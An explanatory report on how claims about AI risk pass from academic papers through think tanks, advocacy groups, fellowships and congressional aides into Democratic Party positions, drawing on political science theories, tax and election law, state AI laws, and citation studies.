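# How AI Risk Claims Travel from Academic Papers through Advocacy Groups into Democratic Party Policy

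## The steps and organisations between a research paper and a party position

An AI risk claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or could cause a particular harm, together with the supporting evidence or argument. In the United States, many such claims begin in research papers, and some become Democratic Party commitments. Few legislators read the papers. Think tanks, advocacy groups, fellowship programmes and congressional aides select findings, restate them and add proposals, often with money from donors who have their own views.

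The claims fall into five broad families. The discrimination claims are that systems for screening job applicants, tenants or borrowers treat some groups worse than others. The job-loss claims are that AI will take over paid work faster than people can find new work. The data-centre claims are that the buildings that house AI's computers raise electricity bills and strain nearby water supplies. The misuse claims are that AI will help people make weapons or break into computer systems. The loss-of-control claims are that AI systems could act against human wishes when people can no longer stop or correct them. The evidence differs a good deal between families. An auditor can test a hiring tool already on sale, but the evidence for loss of control comes from laboratory tests and from arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

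### From publication to adoption

In its simplest form the route has six steps.

1. Researchers publish a claim, usually with conditions attached: this system, these data, these assumptions.
2. An intermediary, meaning any person or organisation that takes research to policymakers, summarises it. A two-page brief keeps the finding and loses most of the conditions.
3. Somebody turns the finding into a proposal. A paper may show that a product does harm without saying who should do what about it, and several quite different laws could answer the same finding.
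4. An aide or a member of Congress takes the proposal up.
5. The office writes it into a bill, an amendment or a speech.
6. Enough of the party adopts it for it to count as the party's position. Political scientists have rival theories of why parties do this.

In step five, lawyers at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel confidentially turn the requests of House members into statutory language. They do not serve the public, so an outside group with a draft law needs a member's office to submit it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which draws on Politico's reporting and official testimony, describes staffers and outside groups drafting legislation with chatbots and leaving the lawyers to fix it. In the 118th Congress (2023–24), the office prepared 30,494 bills and members introduced 10,564, so a study of introduced bills alone would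 miss most of the drafting.

The steps often happen out of order. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* lists agencies, journalists, states and citizens, as well as interest groups, as sources of ideas for bills. Sometimes an office wants a bill before it has an idea. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says aides call to say "my boss wants to do something on AI." Such an office starts at step four and works backwards to a proposal, then to a paper that supports it.

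### Why congressional offices depend on outside help

Congress used to get more of its technical advice in-house. Over 23 years from 1972, its Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports under a politically balanced board of 12 legislators. After the Republicans won the 1994 midterms, Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office, cut spending on committee staff by more than 20 percent and cut staff by a similar share at two other support agencies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. The Government Accountability Office has since built a science and technology team of more than 100 people. But in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a bill that would cut the agency's budget by $200 million, to $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's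 *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026).

Congressional aides may lack time more than expertise. Brookings' *From staff cuts to lagging technology, Congress has a capacity problem* analyses a 2016 survey of 184 senior aides, of whom 62 percent were dissatisfied with the time and resources members had to understand policy. Only 19 percent were dissatisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) found that 81 percent of senior staff felt overwhelmed by the job and 54 percent were satisfied with staff knowledge and skills. The 2024 percentages are rough, since only 138 of more than 2,700 people answered, and the same survey showed satisfaction with in-house expertise rising. But they fit First Branch Forecast's description of aides who have no time to go from one agency's website to the next.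 Outside groups often help such aides by saving them time, through a short brief, a phone call or a draft that looks ready to use.

AI companies offer the same service. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill much of the gap, and that in one year Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined (on all subjects, not only AI). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that aides also use chatbots to draft amendments, prepare hearing questions and write speeches, and that most of the staff interviewed said they did not know the rules for using them.

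### What each kind of organisation may do

An organisation's legal form determines how far it can take a claim from research paper towards party position. *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Chung, 2026) sets out the tax rules for nonprofits, whose types are named after paragraphs of the tax code. The Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC* covers the political committees that raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

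| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | No "substantial part" of its activities | May not support or oppose a candidate | May deduct gifts from taxable income |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Pays tax on any lobbying expenditure | May not support or oppose a candidate | May deduct gifts; stricter public reporting |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Unlimited, if related to its purpose | Some, but not as its primary activity | Generally no deduction |
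| Super PAC | Exists to spend on elections | Unlimited independent spending; no gifts to candidates or coordination with them | No deduction; it reports their names |

Most university centres and think tanks fall under the first row or belong to a public university. University centres produce research and teach. For example, Stanford's AI institute runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff. Think tanks specialise in the second and third steps. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that think tanks are the main outside source of science-based policy documents for government.

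The limit on lobbying by charities is looser than it sounds because the law defines lobbying narrowly. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that the definition generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, discussion of broad social problems without reference to specific legislation, and approaches to the executive branch on matters other than legislation. A university centre can therefore publish a paper on dangerous chatbots, explain it to aides and testify on it by invitation without using any of its lobbying allowance, but urging legislators to vote for a bill on the subject does count towards that allowance.

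By default, the IRS, the federal tax agency, decides whether a charity lobbies too much by weighing all the circumstances, including the staff time and money spent on it. Charities other than churches and private foundations may instead choose a fixed spending limit, though few do. Under the limits in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a think tank that spends $5 million a year on its exempt purposes may spend $400,000 of it on lobbying: $225,000 for the first $1.5 million, plus 5 percent of the remaining $3.5 million. It pays a 25 percent tax on any excess. The limit is capped at $1 million, so an organisation with a $50 million budget may spend only 2 percent of it on lobbying.

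A 501(c)(4) has no such ceiling and, according to the IRS, may make lobbying its primary activity. The limit on its election work is less clear. An article on Mondaq gives 40 percent of annual spending as the customary guide, with no fixed figure in law, and the law firm Steptoe warns that recent court rulings have made the permissible level uncertain. Many groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4), so that the charity can publish the report and the 501(c)(4) can campaign for the bill. They have to be careful with shared staff and money, because a 501(c)(4) that uses its charity's resources for campaign work can put the tax exemption at risk.

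The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. A charity that runs such a programme is still bound by the limits on charities, but a fellow in a member's office does the work of an aide, subject to congressional ethics rules. That includes reading briefs and helping to decide which ones the member sees. Critics quoted by Transformer object to some fellowship programmes' links with the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks the fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress does not hire the people itself.

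Individual donors can pay for any of this, but a gift to a think tank reduces their tax bill, while a gift to a lobbying group generally does not. Private foundations pay tax on whatever they spend on lobbying. Large donors thus have a financial reason to fund research, briefs and training, and to leave the later steps to others. The public can seldom see who gives to charities and 501(c)(4)s. Super PACs must name their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not always appear. If a donor gives to a nonprofit that gives to a super PAC, the filing may show only the nonprofit.

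### How to tell what a party's position is

No person or committee decides Democratic policy on AI. Voters choose the party's candidates in primaries, so its leaders cannot easily keep a dissenter off the ballot, and the national platform does not bind anyone in office. A party position therefore has to be defined as what most of the party's officials publicly commit to.

Every record that could count as the party's position is imperfect. Convention delegates adopt a platform only once every four years, and the 2024 platform predates the disputes of 2026. Bills from party leaders are a better guide to what the whole caucus can accept, though leaders in the minority may introduce bills that they know will never pass. Cosponsors are easy to tally, but signing on to a bill commits a member to very little. A vote is a stronger commitment, but the majority's leaders decide which votes take place,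 and an AI clause often sits inside a huge defence or budget bill that members support or oppose for other reasons. A Democratic president's executive order binds federal agencies at once, but a successor can revoke it. Candidates' pledges cover people not yet in office, but an advocacy group may have written the question that the candidates were answering.

A bill with thirty Democratic cosponsors, in a House caucus of more than two hundred, has the support of a faction. If most of the caucus has signed on, the leaders have endorsed the bill, and candidates in competitive districts repeat its main demand, it is reasonable to call that demand a party position. A state law is evidence of what Democrats in that state want, but only weak evidence of what the national party wants.

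### Evidence that a paper mattered

A paper influenced a bill if, without the paper, the bill would have been different or would not have existed. Nobody can observe that, so researchers look for indirect evidence.

The most visible sign that a paper influenced a bill is a citation in the bill's opening findings or in a committee report, but offices can add one after they have settled everything else. Shared wording is better evidence when it is unusual, such as an odd numerical threshold, though the bill and the paper may both have copied a third document. Testimony shows that a committee wanted to hear from an author, often because its staff already knew what the author would say. It may now be even weaker evidence, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses. Personnel links, such as a former student of the author on a member's staff, show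 how a paper could have reached the office, but offices also hire people who already agree with them. A paper that appeared after the first draft of a bill can hardly have inspired it, unless the aide had seen an early version. If the paper appeared before the draft, lawsuits, news stories and constituent complaints from the same months could also have prompted the bill.

An invented case shows how badly all five can mislead. In January, nurses complain to their representative that their hospital's scheduling software assigns them punishing shifts. In February, their union sends the representative's office a draft law requiring hospitals to audit such software every year. In April, a university centre publishes a study of three hospitals, which finds that the software gave Black nurses fewer free weekends. In May, an aide who joined the office in March, and was previously a fellow at that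 centre, needs evidence for the bill's findings section. The aide comes across a think tank's summary of the study and copies a sentence with its citation. The representative introduces the bill in June, and in September the committee invites the study's lead author to testify.

The audit requirement dates from February, and without the study the bill would have lost only one sentence of its findings. That sentence would have been misleading if the aide had left out that the data came from three hospitals. The public record could still suggest that the study led to the requirement, because it shows a citation, matching words, testimony, a personnel link and a gap of only two months between paper and bill. The study might have helped the bill gain support later, for example if twenty members cosponsored it because its findings mentioned race, but showing that would require separate evidence.

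The February draft settles the question of origin here, but outsiders rarely see such drafts. The lawyers who handle them work in confidence, and the people who remember them have reasons to shade the story. An advocacy group may want credit in front of its donors, and a member may want to claim sole credit for the idea. It is as easy to overlook a paper's influence as to credit it wrongly, because a paper can supply the whole design of a law through an unsigned memo and never appear in a footnote. A persuasive case for influence therefore needs a detail particular to the paper, such as a definition or a threshold, that appears in a dated draft after the office received the paper and was in no other source available to the office.

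## Why parties take up new issues: theories from political science

A paper can shape one member's bill without changing party policy, and political scientists disagree about what does change it. Some theories concern how governments adopt policies in general, and others concern parties specifically. They imply different sequences of events, so a dated record of who asked for what can provide evidence for one theory over another.

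### Windows and long-standing coalitions

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. It started from the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972). In that model, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts, organisations hold "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as well as problems awaiting a decision. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think they should do something about, the policy stream contains the proposals that specialists circulate, and the politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. The streams mostly run separately, but a crisis or an election occasionally opens a policy window,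 a short period in which an advocate can attach a ready proposal to a current problem and find politicians who want it.

Attention shifts much faster than proposals develop. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe ideas "softening" slowly, while most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. If Kingdon is right, a think tank gains most from having a draft ready before a scandal breaks. When a bill on chatbots appears two weeks after a news story about them, its main provisions probably existed already, and the story only affected when the bill was introduced.

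Hundreds of studies apply Kingdon's framework, but Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, writes that its success rests on "shaky foundations". Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it, so a fair test would also have to count the policy windows that closed with nothing adopted. Kingdon's theory is also about federal policy, so it does little to explain why one party would take up an issue before the other.

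Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, first published in 1987, covers longer periods, usually a decade or more. An advocacy coalition consists of groups, officials and experts who share core beliefs about a problem and coordinate over years. Members rarely give up their basic values or their view of the problem, so new research tends to change only details, such as the threshold in a bill. Larger changes come when an outside shock, such as an election, strengthens one coalition against another. Much of the early evidence came from environmental disputes, including the one over development around Lake Tahoe, where the opposing sides stayed recognisable for many years.

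Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that coalitions around a new issue are barely distinct from one another, which lets unlikely partners work together while they are still forming their views. On this account, alliances over AI should begin loose and then harden. Karol (2023) adds in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* that once an issue becomes partisan, a coalition's influence may depend on how strong its party is. Experts who have spent years building a case can then lose their influence after a single election.

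### Parties as alliances of groups

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn et al., 2012) explains party policy through "policy demanders", organised groups that work within a party to get their preferred policies adopted. A union or a civil rights organisation cannot win an election by itself, so several groups agree on a common agenda in which each gets part of what it wants and supports the rest. They hold politicians to this agenda by controlling who gets nominated. Voters cannot tell policy positions apart within an electoral "blind spot", so a party can depart somewhat from majority opinion without losing votes.

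From 1980 to 2000, insiders' favourites usually won the presidential nominations. The evidence from California is more persuasive, because the rules changed there. Between 1914 and 1959, candidates could run in as many parties' primaries as they liked, which made it hard for outside groups to control nominations. The political scientist Seth Masket found that California's legislators were much less partisan in that period and became markedly more partisan after the state abolished the practice.

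McCarty and Schickler (2018), in *On the Theory of Parties*, credit the theory with returning groups to the centre of the subject but list several events it fails to explain. Barack Obama beat the insiders' favourite in 2008, and Donald Trump won in 2016 with very little support from Republican leaders. Endorsements may also follow popularity as much as cause it, since many Republicans declined to endorse Jeb Bush or Marco Rubio in 2016 because they were polling poorly. The 1930s are also hard to explain with the theory. White southern segregationists were arguably the most powerful group in the Democratic Party, yet they could not stop northern Democrats from bringing in African Americans and a union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, even though the alliance between these two groups threatened segregation.

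Applied to AI, the theory implies that the groups that matter most are those that could make a member lose a primary. A union or a super PAC might be able to do this, but a university centre cannot. The theory predicts that a risk claim will become Democratic policy soon after such a group adopts it as a demand, and that the strength of the research behind the claim will matter little.

David Karol, one of Bawn's co-authors, gives politicians a larger role, as managers of the groups. *Party Position Change in American Politics* (Karol 2009) distinguishes three routes by which a party changes its position. In coalition maintenance, an existing ally changes its demands and the party's politicians follow, because they value the ally more than the policy. Trade is the main example, and the change can be fast. In group incorporation, politicians bring a new group into the party, as happened with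 abortion and gun control, and this can take decades. In coalition expansion, no organised group is involved, and leaders may take up a position in the hope of winning voters generally. Karol finds this in the politics of defence spending and taxes. Leaders have the most freedom here, but nobody inside the party holds them to the new position, so they may reverse it just as quickly.

AI could become a party issue by any of these routes. Unions already inside the party might demand limits on automation, or AI safety organisations might become a new constituency with money and volunteers. Or a presidential hopeful might notice that voters dislike data centres.

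Karol's study of gay rights is the most detailed evidence on incorporation. Representative Bella Abzug quietly introduced the first gay rights bill in 1974. She sought no cosponsors and got only one. From 1975 to 1978, fewer than 10 percent of House Democrats cosponsored the main anti-discrimination bill, but every Democrat in Congress now supports gay rights. Public opinion also moved, but it cannot explain the gap between the parties. In 2003–04, thirteen states had one senator from each party, so both answered to the same voters. Among these senators, the Human Rights Campaign, the main gay rights lobby, gave the median Democrat a rating of 75 percent and the median Republican zero.

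Karol also found that many sitting members changed their positions, whereas an older view held that parties change mainly when new members replace old ones. If incumbents do change their positions, a group can try to persuade the members already in Congress instead of having to win elections first, which takes longer and costs more.

### When politicians and voters lead

An older tradition, from Anthony Downs in 1957 to John Aldrich in 1995, treats a party as a team of politicians who want to hold office. According to Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here*, politicians in Downs's account have to attend to groups to win, but the groups may not be the ones who decide. McCarty and Schickler want to restore part of this view. They cite Daniel Schlozman's finding that even large movements, such as organised labour and the Christian right, had to persuade party leaders that an alliance would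 help them win office. They also cite Katherine Krimmel's study of the White House office that dealt with interest groups from Nixon to Reagan, which found that the presidents initiated most of the contact.

A group that ties itself closely to one party can also lose influence, because the party's leaders may take its support for granted, as Paul Frymer has argued of African Americans and the Democrats. Classic studies of lobbying found that groups with allies in both parties, such as farmers and veterans, were the most effective at getting the policies they wanted. An AI group that wins a commitment from the Democrats may therefore become less effective in Congress.

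If politicians lead, polls and election results should shift before the party does, and the party should prefer claims that voters already find believable. Advocates would still supply wording and evidence. This is hard to test because politicians anticipate what both voters and groups want. A senator who speaks against AI layoffs a month before a union endorsement might be responding to polls or seeking the union's support, and researchers can't tell which from the timing alone.

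The two parties may work differently. In *Asymmetric Politics* (2016), Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argued that the Democratic Party is a coalition of social groups, each with problems it wants government to solve, while general principles about government and America's role in the world unite Republicans. On that view, Democratic AI policy should be a set of measures for particular constituencies, such as an anti-discrimination bill for civil rights groups and a layoffs bill for unions. Loss of control of AI would have no obvious place among them, because it threatens everyone rather than one constituency in particular.

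Noel, another of Bawn's co-authors, gives ideas a larger role. He compared the positions of pundits with those of the parties and found that writers formed liberal and conservative camps in the 1950s, when the parties were not yet divided that way, and that the parties later came to match them. McCarty and Schickler think this account of ideology fits the modern Republicans considerably better than the Democrats. If it fits the Democrats at all, their AI demands should come to share a rationale that intellectuals worked out before any group asked for it, perhaps hostility to concentrated corporate power.

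### The quarrel over "the groups"

After Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, Democrats had their own version of this debate. "The groups" became shorthand for progressive nonprofits that press candidates to take positions. Adam Jentleson, a former Senate aide, argued in the New York Times essay *When Will Democrats Learn to Say No?* (2024) that these organisations pull the party away from the voters it needs. His best-known example was a 2019 American Civil Liberties Union questionnaire that asked presidential candidates about gender-affirming care for people in prisons and immigration detention. Harris answered in favour, and Trump's campaign based advertisements on her answer in 2024.

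Defenders of the groups, including the organiser Waleed Shahid, replied that activists had little say in the 2024 campaign, which had courted moderate Republicans and business leaders. They also said that voters were angry about prices. Some added that wealthy donors and consultants are pressure groups too. The questionnaire shows that a nonprofit can extract a commitment that later damages a candidate, but one set of advertisements is not enough evidence that such commitments decided the election. Karol's history also supports part of the reply, since in the 1970s a demand for gay rights looked like something a prudent Democrat should refuse.

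Schlozman and Sam Rosenfeld, in *The Hollow Parties* (2024), put more of the blame on the parties. They describe formal party organisations with shallow roots in people's lives, surrounded by donors, media figures, consultants and issue groups that nobody coordinates. They had earlier objected to Bawn's theory for treating these outside organisations as the party itself. In their account, a party can adopt a group's demand because no one in the party has the authority to weigh it against the others. An AI nonprofit with a few large donors and hardly any members could win a commitment from such a party. That would be weak evidence of what Democratic voters want, and the party might drop the commitment at the first serious opposition.

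### The first state laws on AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff offer the closest test of how AI becomes a partisan issue. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. They also followed the hearings and votes on AI rules that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

The survey found broad agreement on general questions about AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating it immediately, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans). The parties disagreed about how to regulate AI and how it should be used. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, but only 38 percent of Republicans did. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.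 Republicans gave far more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did, though both parties were equally willing to listen to academics on social and ethical questions.

Jacobson and colleagues use the survey and the hearings to identify four possible triggers of partisan division: how advocates define the problem, what policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy field the issue falls under. The laws differed on all four.

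| Law | Main problem under debate | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Racial bias, then secrecy | Opened the tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Required notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Required employers to report applicants' race | A small block of Republicans opposed |
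| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Required insurers to test their systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including racial bias | Paused purchases by police and schools | Some Republican support |

In Idaho the bill's supporters first argued that risk scores could be racially biased. Opponents, including a representative of the state's defence lawyers, answered that the existing bail system was already unfair and that the bias in algorithms was theoretical. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could see how the scores worked, and legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The bill, which had barely got out of committee, passed unanimously. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had helped to draft it. Risk scores threatened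 the insurers' business because courts could use them to release people without bail. A claim familiar from research on algorithms thus became law without the part about race.

The two Colorado bills had very different witnesses. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill or asked for large changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and the only opposing witnesses came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academics helped win Republican votes, which is plausible. But the 2022 bill also differed in that it dealt with government use of AI and faced a much weaker industry, so comparing the two bills does not show how much the academics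 contributed.

The study's most original idea is "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, groups and customary arguments around one field, such as education or criminal justice. Because AI touches many fields, advocates can choose the one where they expect the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate was less of a standard fight over crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the subject to government use of AI in general. Subsystem shopping differs from the more familiar "venue shopping", in which advocates choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

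Democrats and Republicans may also have agreed less than their early votes suggest. A Democrat can support a notice requirement as a first step towards stricter rules, while a Republican supports it hoping that no further rules will follow.

The survey is weak evidence by itself. The response rate was about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the lack of a statistically significant difference between the parties on a question does not establish that they agree. The case studies are richer, but they cover only enacted laws and so miss any bill that failed because of partisanship. The data end in 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect on politics, and none of the laws concerned catastrophic risks.

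In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a larger study of the same years, covering 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. It also found that Democrats were more inclined to support bills that protected consumers, while bills on economic development showed no clear party pattern. Parinandi thought that consumer groups had promoted the consumer protection laws and large companies the economic development laws. The evidence on party control is less clear. Parinandi said that states under unified Democratic government were more inclined to adopt AI policy, but Jacobson and colleagues cite the same research as finding that unified government does not appear to explain adoption.

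### Rival predictions

The theories overlap, and one case can fit several of them. They do differ on what should come first and what should last:

- If Kingdon is right, the proposal that Democrats adopt after a crisis will be older than the crisis, and well-evidenced claims with no draft ready will miss their chance.
- Sabatier's framework implies that the same organisations will line up together on bill after bill, with new research changing thresholds and definitions but seldom anyone's side.
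- If policy demanders run the party, Democrats will adopt a claim after a group with power over nominations does, and will keep it even when it polls badly.
- If politicians and voters lead, polls or election results will move before the party does, and leaders will drop the issue when it stops winning votes.
- Grossmann and Hopkins's account implies separate Democratic bills for separate constituencies, and slow progress for any risk that falls on everyone equally.
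- If Jacobson and colleagues are right, Republican support will fall as bills move from disclosure to binding rules, or from a new technical problem to an old quarrel such as racial justice.

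## What citation data and experiments on legislators show

The theories disagree about who acts first, and researchers have begun to test parts of them with large databases and experiments. These studies measure citations, attention or influence. A citation is a reference to a paper in a policy document, such as a committee report. Attention is the time or notice an official gives a subject, for example by attending a briefing. Influence means the official acts differently because of the research. Citations are easy to count by the million, attention is harder to observe, and only a handful of experiments have measured influence.

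### Who supplies the research that government cites

Most citation studies use Overton, a database that collects documents written for or by policymakers and extracts their references. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) matched Overton to more than 18 million scientific publications and found an average of 0.09 policy citations per publication. Publications with at least one citation averaged 2.32, which implies that about 4 percent had any. The matching depends on DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers attach to articles, so it misses work without one. This is a problem for studying AI, because companies and nonprofits publish a good deal of their research on their own websites. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) notes that Overton also cannot index every policy document, and it would not include a private memo to a senator.

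*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) examined 230,737 papers that intergovernmental bodies cited between 2015 and 2023, and found that a small group of authors received a large share of the citations. An author's earlier citations in policy documents were a crucial predictor of later ones. This concentration was pronounced in climate modelling and weaker in fast-moving fields such as data science. A newcomer with a finding about AI may therefore have a better chance of being cited than one with a finding about climate, although Congress may differ from intergovernmental bodies.

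Kim and colleagues collected nearly two million US policy documents that 231 think tanks and about 100 government organisations produced between 1998 and September 2021. They then examined 81,163 policy documents that government organisations had cited, and called a document "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific paper. Documents that cited no scientific papers came mostly from other government organisations. Science-based ones came most often from think tanks, which supplied close to 58 percent of those that Congress cited.

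One scientific reference is a lenient standard for "science-based". The comparison also covers only think tanks, governments and intergovernmental bodies, not companies, trade associations or university centres, so it cannot show whether Congress learns more about AI from think tanks than from Google.

Congressional committees tend to favor think tanks that share the majority's politics. Kim and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that the odds of a House committee document citing a left-leaning think tank were about 50 percent higher under Democratic control than under Republican control, while the odds of its citing a right-leaning one were about 20 percent lower. In the Senate, Democratic control raised the odds for left-leaning think tanks by almost 40 percent but made no clear difference for right-leaning ones. An election that changes the majority can therefore change how often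 committees cite an intermediary, even if its research stays the same.

Think tanks, too, mostly cite their own side. Left-leaning ones cite each other roughly ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cite each other a little more than twice as often as they cite the left. Some of this gap exists because the sample has 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones. But that doesn't explain why the share of left-leaning think tanks' citations that went to their own side rose steadily over two decades, while the right's share showed no clear trend. Kim and colleagues connect the rise with the spread of single-issue advocacy organisations on the left. A Democratic aide who reads five briefs on hiring algorithms may therefore be reading about the same two or three studies repeatedly.

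Documents that cite science are less insular, especially when the science is highly cited. They more often cite organisations with no clear ideology, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, but do not cite the other side much more. Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether science reduces the division or whether less divisive subjects attract more science.

### Democrats and Republicans cite different science

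Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, compared 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. The gap between left- and right-leaning think tanks was more than fivefold. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it produced on average 196 more scientific citations in the next two-year Congress. (The study's funders included Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, both progressive organisations, as well as the Sloan and Peterson foundations.)

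Most of the committee documents are hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements. A citation in them usually shows that a witness knew a paper, and the witness may never have discussed it with a member. The study also assigns each document to the party in control, so a paper cited by a Republican's witness at a Democratic-led hearing counts as Democratic. The 1.8 figure therefore partly measures whom the majority invites.

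The two sides also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers in the study had citations from both. Without partisanship, the figure would still have been only 12 to 13 percent, because many papers have just one citation. Differences in agenda explain only some of the gap. On the minimum wage, for example, Furnas and colleagues compared a document from the left-of-centre Urban Institute with one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. The first mostly cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the second mostly cited research on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

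Trust may be part of the explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 aides, civil servants, lobbyists and other political professionals. They found that 96 percent of the Democrats at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of the Republicans. Another possibility is that scientists, most of whom are Democrats, study subjects that interest Democratic politicians, which would give those politicians more to cite.

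A follow-up study by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, put the share of papers cited by both sides at 6.7 percent, against an expected 14.1 percent. These papers are the most prominent in their fields. They are older than papers cited by one side and less likely to be preprints, meaning papers released before peer review. Overlap was about half the expected level in economics and energy, but only 20 to 25 percent of the expected level in computer science. These patterns suggest that research on AI risk is less likely to give the parties a common set of facts, because much of it is computer science, much of it first appears as preprints, and hardly any of it is old.

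Two sides that cite the same paper may not agree about it. Furnas told Kellogg Insight, in *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026), that one side may sometimes cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably.

When a new majority takes over a committee in January, the scientific literature is almost the same as it was in December. If citations then jump, the most likely reason is that the new majority looked for science or invited witnesses who brought it. That would mean the party's priorities came before the citations. Research could still have shaped those priorities ten years earlier, but the new citations are not evidence that it did.

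Furnas and colleagues separate "substantive" use of research, which helps a policymaker decide, from "strategic" use, which supports a decision already made. They also mention "conceptual" use, in which research gradually changes how policymakers see a problem. Citation counts cannot distinguish substantive from strategic use and may miss conceptual use, so they can neither establish nor rule out that a paper caused a party's position.

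### Attention to AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on attention to AI in state legislatures. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, sending each office one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or a plain introduction to the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

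The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, and the researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic messages did equally well, regardless of party. Legislatures with more resources responded more overall, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

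The percentages are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain introduction, a rise of 34 percent would bring the number to 67. Schiff and Schiff explain in their summary that the plain email linked only to the organisation's website, while the others offered a fact sheet or a story about AI. Some of the increase may have occurred simply because people prefer reading about a subject to reading about the organisation that sent the email.

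Clicks are also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A click takes a second, commits the legislator to nothing, and may come from an aide. Opponents of AI regulation have as much reason as supporters to see what the other side is sending. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could even weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies. An AI group that judged its emails by clicks alone would miss such a loss of support.

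*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether legislators lead the public or follow it, comparing about 4.9 million public Twitter posts using the hashtag #AI with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members posted 22.4 percent more than their average. When members' posting was one standard deviation higher, the public posted only 2.4 percent more than its average.

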